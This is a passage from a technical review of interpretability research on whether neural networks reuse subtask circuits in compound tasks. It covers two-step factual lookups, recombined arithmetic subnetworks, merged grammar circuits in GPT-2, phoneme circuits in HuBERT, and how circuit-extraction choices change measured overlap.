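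Addition in GPT-NeoX-20B is a simpler example. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens to study how the model adds two numbers. In 64% of cases, only one of the two ever became the top-scoring token at the final position. The model is good at these sums, and adding reliably requires both numbers, so the other number must have been there in a form that the logit lens did not reveal. A director's name could be present in the same way during the film task.

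Interventions are better evidence, but one can have no effect because it changed the activations along the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes can read a variable accurately along directions the network does not use. Changing the activations along such a direction would have little effect even if the network did use the variable. Probes with a penalty on large weights found directions much closer to those identified by a causal search.

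Shalev Merin replaced whole activations in Qwen2.5-7B on two-step arithmetic problems, which avoids having to find the right direction. Each problem defines b as a sum or difference of two digits and a as k plus or minus b, and asks for a. At the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted b with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value, but the model's answer did not depend on the activations there.

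The main experiment used pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate results. For example, 4 + (2 + 1) and 2 + (4 + 1) both equal 7, with intermediate results of 3 and 5. If the model stores the 5 and passes it on, copying it into the first problem should produce 4 + 5 = 9. Shalev Merin replaced the activations in every layer at all five positions between the equation for b and the position where the model gives its answer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the digit that differed between the problems produced it in 88% to 90%.

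Like Llama in *All for One*, Qwen seems to combine the original numbers late instead of storing b along the way. It may still compute b at the answer position, or it may have memorised the combinations of three digits. When the paired problems had different answers, the replacement also produced the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, so the model may pass along some partial result separately from b.

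For the film task, one could extract the circuit for naming a film's director and ablate it while the model answers questions about directors' birth years. If this reduced accuracy much more than ablating an equally large circuit for an unrelated fact about films, the model would be using parts of the director circuit even though the logit lens does not reveal the director.

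## Two-step lookups: whether the second step needs its own copy

To name the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born, a model can look up the country, Mexico, and then its capital, Mexico City. If it does both in one forward pass, a circuit for capitals in its early layers will already have run by the time it reaches "Mexico". The model then needs another way of finding capitals in its later layers, even though the early circuit is good enough for the plain question "What is the capital of Mexico?" (A direct route from Kahlo to Mexico City would avoid the problem.)

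Recent work supports this constraint but finds exceptions. Small transformers trained from scratch can usually use a fact as the second step of a lookup only if it appeared as a second step in training. This requirement largely disappears in models that run the same layers twice, and a change to the training data can remove it for a standard transformer too.

Large models still have trouble with such questions when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. Although the models had learned every fact, they combined two facts from memory correctly only 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts, they answered at least 94% of questions correctly on chains of up to three facts. The layer constraint would explain this gap, since heads in any layer can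 attend to the prompt, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. The experiment measured only answers, so other explanations are possible.

### A circuit that forms long after memorisation

The clearest early evidence for a second copy comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied two-step arithmetic. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, they generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities, each fact linking one entity to another through one of 200 relations. A two-step question gives an entity and two relations, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain.

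They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts, but built the two-step training examples from only 95% of them, the familiar facts. The other 5%, the set-aside facts, appeared in training only as single facts.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new two-step questions about familiar facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on these questions became almost perfect only after about 50 times as much training, a kind of delayed generalisation called grokking. On questions that combined two set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

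Wang and colleagues found the circuit by using the logit lens and swapping activations between runs with different inputs. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the intermediate result in layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Layers 5 to 8 combine it with the second relation to find the answer. The intermediate result was readable in layer 5 even before grokking, but it had very little influence on the answer until the upper layers learned to use it.

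Wang and colleagues explain the slow change by comparing how much each solution has to store. A model that memorises needs every single fact and every two-step answer. The two-stage circuit needs the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that serve as second steps:

$$N_{\text{memorised}} = F + \phi F_{\text{familiar}}, \qquad N_{\text{two-stage}} \le 2F$$

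With 40,000 single facts, 38,000 of them familiar, and 7.2 two-step training examples per familiar fact (φ), memorising takes 313,600 entries and the two-stage circuit takes at most 80,000. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, should favour the two-stage circuit because it needs fewer entries. As this account predicts, the model generalised sooner when the researchers raised φ or the penalty.

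The same account explains the failure on set-aside facts. No training example uses them as a second step, so training puts no pressure on the model to copy them into its upper layers.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, the model had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. It could look up both values in parallel in its lower layers, and it succeeded on set-aside facts. In the second, the first four layers shared their weights with the last four, so every fact in the lower half was also in the upper half. The model then began to compose set-aside facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones.

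### Which step fails

Wang and colleagues' hardest test used set-aside facts for both steps, so it could not show which step was responsible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with set-aside facts in neither step, only the first, only the second, or both. They also trained a looped version of the model, which runs a set of layers and then feeds the result through the same layers again.

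| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 100% | 100% |
| Set aside | Familiar | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Familiar | Set aside | Near chance | 97% |
| Set aside | Set aside | Near chance | 84% |

A set-aside fact can therefore serve as the first step but not the second, as we would expect if only the lower layers store it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, had found the same requirement for individual facts. When they removed certain facts from the second step of the training questions, the model failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step.

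Zhang and colleagues also examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. The lower layers have found the answer to a one-step question by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A fitted linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly for one-step questions, but much less well for two-step questions.

They then trained only the upper layers on the set-aside facts, supplying each entity and relation as internal activations instead of tokens. This training included no two-step questions, yet accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. This is the most direct support for the missing-copy explanation, because composition improved when they supplied the missing lookup.

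The intermediate result may also arrive too late. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that in a similar eight-layer model, it became readable around layer 5 for familiar facts but only from layer 7 for set-aside ones, which leaves almost no layers for a second lookup. But Wang and colleagues found it in layer 5 in both cases.

### Using the same layers twice

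A looped transformer can use one stored copy of a fact for either step. The first pass finds "Mexico", and the second pass runs the same layers again with "Mexico" available. Kohli and colleagues found that a four-layer block could compose held-out facts when run twice but not when run once. A standard eight-layer model, which does as much computation as the looped one, also could not compose them.

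But access to the stored fact is not always enough. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test in which the set-aside facts concerned a separate group of 500 entities. A looped transformer answered 71.1% of new questions correctly for the familiar group but only 8.3% for the separate group. After the first pass, the model gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both groups. But the activation that carried this result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's input embedding, the vector the model receives when the entity appears in a question.

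Fu and colleagues corrected this without any training. Between the passes, they mixed the activation h with the embedding e of the entity it most strongly indicated:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)h + \alpha e$$

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the separate group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about α = 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% for both groups. The model had the second fact and the circuit for finding it, but the intermediate result was in the wrong form. Sums with and without variables use the same adder, which did not have this problem because the lookup gave it numbers in the usual format.

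Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a standard eight-layer transformer to compose set-aside facts perfectly, even though it saw no two-step questions about them in training. They showed it each individual fact a second time, with a filler token that moved the fact to the position it would occupy as a second step.

Both kinds of fact had to appear in the new format. When only the set-aside facts did, the model failed to compose them. When the researchers removed all two-step questions from training, it could not compose even familiar facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the set-aside facts to a procedure that the model learns from the familiar ones. Their result shows that a standard transformer does not need looping to compose facts it has never seen composed, but the new data may have led the model to store second copies of the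 facts, so whether one copy of each is enough remains open.

### Early and late lookups in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same sequence in six pretrained models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since these might not require two steps.

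"Hopping Too Late" used a patchscope to decode activations on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate answer (here, John Lennon) first became readable at the end of the song title in layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token of the prompt in layer 13.5. When the model knew both facts but got the combined question wrong, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. This fits the idea that the first lookup sometimes finishes too late, although in two of the six models the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

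To test the idea, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. The earlier layers could then use information that had originally been computed only after they ran. Depending on the model and position, this could correct 32% to 66% of the failures.

Those figures are an upper estimate of the method's usefulness, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs, and patching some of them may disturb the model in a way that happens to produce the right answer. A fair comparison would be how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer. Back-patching also doesn't isolate the second lookup. At the end of "Imagine", it worked best with activations from fairly early layers,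 probably because the extra layers help the model finish the first lookup.

Model editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a model's weights, provides more specific evidence of separate copies. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that models retrieve a fact in shallow MLP layers when asked for it directly, but in deeper ones when it is the second step of a longer question. Edits to the shallow layers therefore often fail to change the answer to the longer question.

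*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found a matching pattern, with edits to early layers working best for first steps and edits to late layers working best for second steps. Writing the new fact into six layers at once raised two-step accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, almost doubling it. These results show where an added copy of a fact is useful, but the model may have stored the original elsewhere.

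Storing the facts in the right order is still not sufficient. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned a model on invented facts, confining first-step facts to its lower layers and second-step facts to its upper layers, but the model still could not combine them.

Two-step lookups may fail partly because the intermediate result is in a form the second lookup can't use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found evidence for this with edited facts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model fine-tuned to learn that someone is now a citizen of Japan can say so, but often fails to name the head of state of that person's country. Shi replaced the activation at the end of the phrase describing the person's country with the activation the original model has when it reads the new country's name. This raised accuracy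 from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. In separate tests on unedited models, inserting the intermediate result helped in early and middle layers but not in late ones, so the result has to arrive early enough as well as in a usable form.

Some models may not keep the steps in such a strict order. Liu and colleagues found that in longer chains, final answers became readable before intermediate ones. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention selects among them. In GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, disturbing early activations at the last few tokens affected the answer more than disturbing those at the subject of the question. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. The step-by-step account therefore seems to fit the stronger model better.

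### Low overlap with the steps still present

A second copy makes circuit overlap misleading. Suppose the circuit for finding someone's country has 100 components, and the circuit for finding a capital has another 100, all in early layers. The compound circuit uses 90 components from the first and 100 new ones in later layers that also find capitals. The union of the two subtask circuits covers only 90 of its 190 components, or 0.47, so more than half of the compound circuit would count as bridge components, even though every component in it helps carry out one of the two steps.

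The other standard tests would not reveal the duplicate. The union circuit would fail on the compound task because it lacks the late copy. Removing the late copy would damage the compound task but not the simple capital question. Removing components that only pass information between steps has the same effect.

Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the intermediate result. If replacing "Mexico" with "Japan" just before the late components changes the answer to Tokyo, and similar swaps work for many other countries, those components are finding capitals.

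We should also expect more reuse of the first step's circuit than of the second's. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer provides some evidence that the first step's circuit is reused. They took the layer-5 activation from a one-step question and inserted it while the model processed a two-step question with the same intermediate result. As training went on, the model gave the correct final answer more often after this swap, and its accuracy on new two-step questions also rose. The first lookup therefore produces an interchangeable result in both tasks, but the swap does not show that exactly the same components produce it.

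The primitive task may also have a late copy that its circuit omits. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found several equivalent paths for retrieving the same fact, but could not establish whether models normally use the deeper ones. If extraction misses such a path in the primitive task and the compound task depends on it, the path will look new in the compound task's circuit.

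### Writing down the first step

When a model writes "Mexico" before giving its answer, the next forward pass receives "Mexico" as an ordinary input token. The model's early circuit for capitals can then do the second step, so the model doesn't need another copy of the circuit in later layers. The written word also has the embedding that the circuit normally receives. Fu and colleagues had to restore that embedding by hand in their looped model.

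*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) compared small transformers with and without written steps. A model that answered without written steps could use a fact learned from one-step questions in a two-step question only if it had seen the fact in the same position there during training. When models wrote out the steps, they always generalised to facts that training had never used as a second step, but never to unseen first entities. Results for other omissions varied between training runs. Writing out the steps removes the layer constraint, but the model still has to learn to write the correct intermediate result.

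When a model writes out the intermediate step, each pass needs its own circuit for comparison. The circuit for the pass that produces "Mexico" can be compared with the circuit for finding a person's country, and the circuit for the pass that produces "Mexico City" with the circuit for finding a capital. Both could match closely even if the same model, when it has to answer immediately, uses a late copy of the second step that neither primitive circuit contains.

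## Recombining extracted subnetworks: arithmetic rules and speech sounds

When a model writes down an intermediate result, it computes the second step in a new forward pass, with that result as ordinary input. Researchers can set up the same process by extracting a subnetwork for each step and feeding the output of the first into the second. They can also merge the masks for several subnetworks and test what the resulting network can do. In both cases the researchers combine the parts, so success shows that the network contains parts that work together, but not whether it ever combines them itself.

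### Five arithmetic rules in one network

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trains a feedforward network on five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The last rule combines addition and multiplication. The network receives a and b as seven binary digits each and gives all five answers on every pass, each in its own block of seven output units. Each answer keeps only its last seven binary digits, so all the arithmetic is modulo 128. The network has three hidden layers of 300 units and 194,700 weights. It was trained on half of a sample of 5,000 pairs, drawn from the 16,384 possible pairs of numbers.

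A penalty on the average size of the weights in each layer pushed unneeded weights towards zero. The recombination experiment used four penalty strengths, labelled 0, 1, 5 and 10, with 30 networks at each.

To find the circuit for a rule r, the researchers set one weight q at a time to zero and measured how much the rule's seven outputs changed:

$$S_{r,q} = \mathbb{E}_x \left\| f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x) \right\|^2$$

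Here f_r(x) is the network's output for the rule on input x, and the version with (−q) is the output without weight q. In each layer's weight matrix, the circuit keeps the quarter of the weights with the highest scores, except any that score practically zero. Without a penalty, the circuit keeps close to 25% of the weights. With a penalty of strength 5, it keeps far fewer, because most weights no longer have any effect. The smallest circuit for a(a + b) in any of the 120 networks had about 1.1% of the weights, or roughly 2,200.

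The penalty also made the selected weights more specific to individual rules. On a scale from 0 (every selected weight matters equally to all five rules) to 1 (each matters to only one), the median for weights leading into the third hidden layer rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 at strength 5. The weights leading into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialised. Apparently, several rules share computation in the early layers and are handled more separately in later ones.

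### Two ways to rebuild a(a + b)

Since a(a + b) equals a² + ab, it can be computed from the other rules in two ways. The sequential route feeds the addition circuit's output into the multiplication circuit together with a. The parallel route runs the circuits for a² and ab separately and feeds both outputs into the addition circuit. Neither route combines the masks or involves further training.

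| Step | a = 3, b = 2 | a = 12, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: a + b | 5 | 21 |
| Sequential: (a + b) × a | 15 | 252, which becomes 124 |
| Parallel: a² | 9 | 144, which becomes 16 |
| Parallel: ab | 6 | 108 |
| Parallel: a² + ab | 15 | 124 |

Dropping the higher digits at every step doesn't affect the final answer, so two perfect routes would always agree.

Between steps, the researchers turned every output above 0.5 into a one and the rest into zeros. Suppose the addition circuit's outputs for 3 + 2 are 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. Thresholding turns these into 0000101, which is how the network would receive a 5 as input. This removes small errors, but an output on the wrong side of 0.5 changes the number. If the last output were 0.4, the multiplication circuit would receive 4 instead of 5 and, when multiplying by 3, should answer 12 instead of 15.

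The researchers compared both routes with the circuit they had extracted directly for a(a + b) and divided each accuracy by the full network's accuracy on that rule. The sequential route averaged slightly higher than the parallel one at all four penalty strengths. At strengths 5 and 10, both routes matched or exceeded the full network. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the circuits were much larger and preserved their own rules less well.

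The sequential route's small advantage is unsurprising because its second circuit receives one number that is certain to be right, the original a. The addition circuit at the end of the parallel route receives two computed numbers, which could both be wrong.

A network's parts can outperform the full network. The full network has to compute a(a + b) in a single pass through three hidden layers, while each route makes two passes and cleans up the numbers in between. The full network was also far from perfect at this rule, getting only 78.2% of the binary digits right in the weakest case.

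### What relative accuracy hides

Accuracy here is the share of binary digits that are correct, which is a lenient measure. Answering 12 instead of 15 would score 71%, because five of the seven digits are correct. Answering 0 every time would score about 57%, because products of random numbers often end in one or more binary zeros. That would be a relative accuracy of 0.73 against the weakest full network. A relative accuracy somewhat below 1 is therefore hard to interpret, and the results at strengths 5 and 10 are more convincing.

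The researchers also report a reconstruction score, which divides relative accuracy by the share of weights in the directly extracted circuit for a(a + b). The score increases with the penalty, but it does not compare the sizes of the routes, because it uses the same denominator for the parallel route, which has three circuits, and the sequential route, which has two.

The researchers scored the weights and tested the circuits on the same half of the data, which could make the circuits look better than they are. But the sequential route is a harder test than this suggests, because its multiplication circuit receives a + b and a, not a and b. If the 5,000 pairs are a random sample, about 70% of these new pairs were in neither half of the data, so they weren't used to train or select the circuit.

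Even so, the result follows almost automatically if each circuit does its own rule well. Any accurate adder and multiplier will compute a(a + b) when someone passes the adder's sum to the multiplier, even if they come from different networks. The researchers compared the routes only with the full network's single-pass answer. They could also have run the full network twice, first for the sum and then, with that sum as an input, for the product. The difference between that score and a route's score would show how much accuracy is lost by extracting the circuits.

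### Does the network use these parts for its own answer?

The network also computes a(a + b) by itself, and it would be interesting to know whether it uses the weights for addition and multiplication to do so. The researchers kept unions of two or more circuits and tested them on all five rules. The unions preserved performance on the rules whose circuits they combined and did worse on the others.

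This poor result was inevitable for the compound rule. A weight that leads to an output unit for a(a + b) cannot affect the outputs for a + b or ab, so it scores zero for both of those rules. The union of the addition and multiplication circuits therefore leaves out every weight leading to the compound rule's outputs, which then give the same answer whatever the hidden layers compute. The same applies to every omitted rule, so these tests are also weak evidence that the circuits are specialised.

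A fair test would keep the union's weights in the first three matrices and restore the output weights for a(a + b). If the network then gave the right answers, and did worse with mismatched unions of the same size, it would probably be using the features that addition and multiplication need. The existing data would also show how much of the circuit for a(a + b) lies in the union of the other two circuits. The researchers counted how many weights serve each combination of rules but did not calculate this overlap.

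Whatever the overlap, the network cannot follow the sequential route literally, since it gives a + b only at its output.

### Merging grammar circuits in GPT-2

Merging masks is a more demanding way to combine circuits because the circuits must then share one forward pass. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 small in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. Their method, DiscoGP, trains one mask over the weights and another over the connections between attention heads and MLPs. They call the resulting circuit of weights and connections a sheaf.

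DiscoGP's training loss has three parts. The first rewards the circuit for giving the same answer as the full model. The second rewards the rest of the model for doing no better than chance when the circuit is removed, which helps make the circuit complete. The third penalises the circuit's size. DiscoGP sets everything outside the circuit to zero.

Yu and colleagues extracted circuits for six tasks that require GPT-2 to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". The circuits contain about 0.2% to 1.6% of the weights and 2% to 6% of the connections. The researchers then took the union of each pair of circuits and tested it on both original tasks, where guessing would get 50% right.

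| Choice | Circuit alone | Worst union | Best union |
|---|---|---|---|
| herself / himself | 99.0% | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| herself / themselves | 100% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| this sketch / sketches | 94.7% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| those cacti / cactus | 95.3% | 90.5% | 100% |
| those good documentaries / documentary | 96.0% | 90.3% | 94.4% |
| this lost foot / feet | 95.7% | 91.2% | 94.9% |

Most unions lower accuracy by a few percentage points, much less than in the string edits. These tasks are also much easier for a damaged circuit, since GPT-2 only has to choose between two words, while the string-edit model had to get every symbol right. The worst case is the union of the "themselves" and "cacti" circuits, which lowered accuracy on "themselves" from 100% to 80.3% but raised it on "cacti" from 95.3% to 100%.

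Yu and colleagues hope such unions can handle more complex tasks without a new search for each one. Their experiment does not test this, because it measures only whether the union still performs the original tasks. A small step toward testing it would be to check whether the model chooses "herself" over both "himself" and "themselves". That choice requires both gender and number, which the union of the first two circuits in the table should be able to supply. It would still not be g(f(x)), since neither the gender choice nor the number choice depends on the result of the other.

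### Circuits for speech sounds

*CircuitTree* goes further by merging dozens of circuits instead of two and testing them on a task that none of them can do alone. The circuits come from HuBERT, a pretrained transformer that turns a speech recording into a series of vectors. HuBERT doesn't predict words, so researchers add a small classifier that predicts a label from the vectors.

The same three researchers had already adapted DiscoGP to speech. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, used recordings of English syllables with one vowel and one consonant, in either order, from 20 speakers. They looked for one circuit that could tell 15 vowels apart and another that could tell 24 consonants apart. As a control, they ran the same search on a network with random weights and a random classifier. The accuracies on test recordings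 were:

| | Vowels | Consonants |
|---|---|---|
| Full HuBERT with a trained classifier | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Circuit from HuBERT | 89.2% | 79.4% |
| Circuit from a random network | 77.3% | 57.4% |

The vowel circuit is almost ten percentage points more accurate than the full model, so the search did more than isolate what the model had already learned. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning a mask works partly like fine-tuning, and that removing weights may also remove noise. The random network is stronger evidence that the search itself can produce the ability, since choosing which of its weights and connections to keep was enough to identify 77.3% of vowels, compared with about 7% by guessing. Pretraining makes a much larger difference for consonants.

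*CircuitTree* extracts 39 smaller circuits, one for each vowel and consonant. Each circuit detects whether its sound occurs anywhere in the syllable. To identify a vowel, *CircuitTree* runs all 15 vowel circuits and picks the vowel whose confidence exceeds its threshold by the most. The thresholds are set on separate recordings.

### Density domination and interference

For every pair of vowels, a plain union of the two circuits was clearly worse at telling the vowels apart than the two circuits were when run separately. *CircuitTree* attributes this to two problems.

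The researchers call one of them density domination. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the union of a sparse and a dense circuit consists mostly of the dense one and tends to behave like it. Their remedy is to scale the weights and connections. For circuit i and mask matrix k, the scale factor is

$$\sigma_i(k) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{t(k)}{d_i(k)},\,[0.05,\,5]\right), \qquad t(k) = \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n(k)\Big)^{1/N}$$

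Here d_i(k) is the share of the matrix that circuit i keeps, and t(k) is the geometric mean of these shares over all N circuits. "Clip" means that factors below 0.05 become 0.05 and factors above 5 become 5.

If one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix's 10,000 weights (200) and another keeps 18% (1,800), the geometric mean of the two fractions is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06. Dividing this mean by each circuit's fraction gives a factor of 0.06/0.02 = 3 for the sparse circuit and 0.06/0.18 = 1/3 for the dense one. The number of weights times the factor is 600 for both, so neither circuit outweighs the other.

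An ordinary mask only keeps or removes weights, but this scaling can make a weight up to five times larger or twenty times smaller, so the merged network is no longer strictly a part of HuBERT. Csordás and colleagues had avoided fractional masks for this reason.

Density domination also does not hold in general. In the GPT-2 experiments, the circuits for "himself" and "themselves" contain 1.4% to 1.6% of the weights on average, while those for "sketches" and "cactus" contain about 0.2%. In all four unions of these circuits, accuracy fell on the denser circuit's task and rose on the sparser one's, the opposite of what density domination would predict.

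Interference is the other problem, and it can occur even when densities match. A weight that one circuit needs may harm another circuit that works with that weight switched off. This may be the more likely explanation for at least some of the losses in the string edits, where the circuits in each union had similar densities.

The researchers test each merge for interference. They go through the mask matrices from input to output. At each one, they provisionally replace the circuits' separate masks with their union and run all the circuits involved. They keep the union only if every circuit's F1 score stays within 0.02 of its score without merging. Otherwise, each circuit keeps its own mask for that matrix. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a sound and rarely reports it by mistake.)

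With both scaling and this test, merged pairs performed about as well as separate ones. The researchers do not report results for scaling or the merge test alone, so we don't know how much each problem contributed to the original damage.

### A tree that keeps earlier merges

Merging 15 vowels raises the question of what order to merge them in. The simplest schedule is linear and adds one vowel at a time to a growing cluster. At every step, all the vowels in the cluster need retesting. For n circuits, this takes

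$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} - 1$$

circuit tests for each matrix. A balanced schedule merges single vowels into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, which takes about n log₂ n tests. With 15 vowels, the linear schedule needs 119 tests for each matrix and the balanced one 59.

The tree preserves the sharing found in earlier merges when a later merge fails. Suppose the circuits for two vowels can share a certain matrix, and so can those for two other vowels, but all four together cannot. A method that restarted from the original masks at each round would lose all sharing of that matrix. CircuitTree records which matrices each merge made common, so each pair keeps its own shared version. To find a vowel's mask for a matrix, one starts at the top of the tree and moves down towards that vowel, stopping at the first level where the matrix is shared. If there is no such level, the vowel uses its original mask.

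The researchers also tried a schedule that always merges the two most compatible clusters next. The accuracies on all 15 vowels were:

| Schedule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No merging | 82.3% |
| Linear | 77.9% |
| Balanced | 81.8% |
| Most compatible first | 82.2% |

The order matters, since the linear schedule lost 4.4 percentage points and the balanced one only 0.5. The linear schedule's loss also shows the limits of the merge test, which checks only whether each circuit can still recognise its own vowel. Small changes in confidence can add up when 15 circuits are compared to choose one answer.

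The separate circuits and two of the three merged versions probably do better than the full HuBERT model, and the linear version slightly worse. *CircuitTree* gives the full model's accuracy as 86.4%, which would put every schedule well below it, but this figure matches the training accuracy that Wei and colleagues reported. Their test accuracy was 79.8%.

### Where the syllables come from

To transcribe syllables, the researchers merged the 15 vowel circuits into one tree and the 24 consonant circuits into another. They then extracted another circuit, the gate, which detects whether the vowel or the consonant comes first. If the consonant tree outputs "b", the vowel tree outputs "a" and the gate indicates that the consonant came first, the system outputs "ba".

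The merged system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the 39 phoneme circuits remained separate, which is a small loss for a merger of that size. Both scores are far above chance, because 15 vowels, 24 consonants and two orders give 720 possible answers.

But transcription does not depend on the merger, since the separate circuits can do it slightly better with the same gate. Each of the 39 phoneme circuits detects only whether its sound is present, so none could distinguish "ba" from "ab". The gate supplies the order, and a fixed template written by the researchers puts the two sounds in that order. The new ability therefore comes partly from outside the merged circuits, much as the researchers supplied the order of operations for a(a + b).

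The scores are about what one would expect if the vowel and consonant circuits produced their answers separately. The unmerged vowel circuits are right 82.3% of the time. If the gate made no mistakes and errors on vowels and consonants were independent, the consonant circuits would need to be right 80% of the time to give 66.0%, which is very close to the 79.4% that Wei and colleagues found with a single consonant circuit. The syllable task doesn't require the vowel circuits to use a result from the consonant circuits, so it has the same parallel structure as the "inside" and "contact" puzzles.

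### How much the merged circuits share

*CircuitTree* reports that all phonemes share 30.3% of the mask matrices, and at least some phonemes share 99.5%. It concludes that most of each phoneme's circuitry comes from a common pool.

These percentages count whole matrices, not individual weights. Each phoneme has 193 matrices, 144 for weights and 49 for connections. A matrix counts as partly shared after one successful merge between any two phonemes, and the balanced schedule makes 19 attempts in its first round, so a figure close to 100% is fairly easy to reach. Most matrices still differ between at least some phonemes, so the system presumably has to run HuBERT separately for each sound, as it did before merging.

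More importantly, the researchers created this sharing by merging the circuits. When two circuits merge a matrix, each gains the other's weights, even if their original masks had none in common. Passing the merge test shows that both circuits still work with the added weights, but not that they originally used the same weights for the same purpose, as reuse requires. The overlap between the original 39 masks would be better evidence about HuBERT itself, particularly if the masks for similar sounds, such as "b" and "p", overlapped more than those for dissimilar ones.

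Two controls would help to interpret the tolerance. The first is to merge each phoneme's circuit with random masks of the same density and measure how often a matrix passes the test when the added weights have no function. The second is to repeat the whole procedure on a randomly initialised HuBERT. Training masks on such a network can be enough to identify 77.3% of vowels, so merged circuits from a network that has learned nothing about speech might also transcribe passably.

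## How extraction choices change the answer

Every comparison between a union and a compound circuit depends on which circuits the extraction method returns. If a task has several valid circuits, the compound circuit may match one but not another, so the measured overlap will depend on the search as much as on the network.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task with different parts. Their main example is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". They extracted a first circuit, R, with DiscoGP, the mask-training method that Yu and colleagues had used on grammar tasks. Then they ran the search again with an extra penalty on connections already in R:

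$$L_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

E is the set of all connections, and σ(l_e) approaches 1 as the mask settles on keeping connection e.

The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's 32,491 connections and share only 96 of them, an IoU of 4.1%. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one every time. On Chen and colleagues' other benchmarks, the pairs of circuits had IoUs of 5% to 11%, and accuracy never fell below 91%. These tests are fairly lenient, as are Yu and colleagues' tests, which use choices between two words.

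Circuits also vary without the penalty. Across 20 searches from different random starting points, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, although each circuit had nearly 1,000 connections and almost perfect accuracy. (This is a harsh way to count. A connection that each search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.)

Suppose the first step of a compound task, f, has two valid circuits like these, with 1,000 connections each and 80 in common. The compound circuit has 2,000 connections, 1,000 from the first version of f's circuit and 1,000 from g's. If the search for f returns the first version, the union of the f and g circuits covers the whole compound circuit. If it returns the second, coverage falls to 0.54, and a researcher would count the other 920 connections as a bridge, even though the network is the same.

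Pooling many versions of f's circuit would avoid missing the right one, but the union would be so large that it would cover a good part of almost any circuit. The 20 circuits from random starts together contain 6,560 connections, a fifth of the model's total.

### How independent are the alternatives?

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task and that no small core is essential. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though the circuits share only 96 of the second's 1,289 connections. If the circuits were independent, the second should have kept the model working without the first. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes once the first circuit is gone.

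Other evidence also suggests that a few connections matter more than most. A path of three connections, from the token embeddings through the first MLP and one head in a late layer to the output, got 86.7% of examples right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, while removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. When the researchers barred their search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task.

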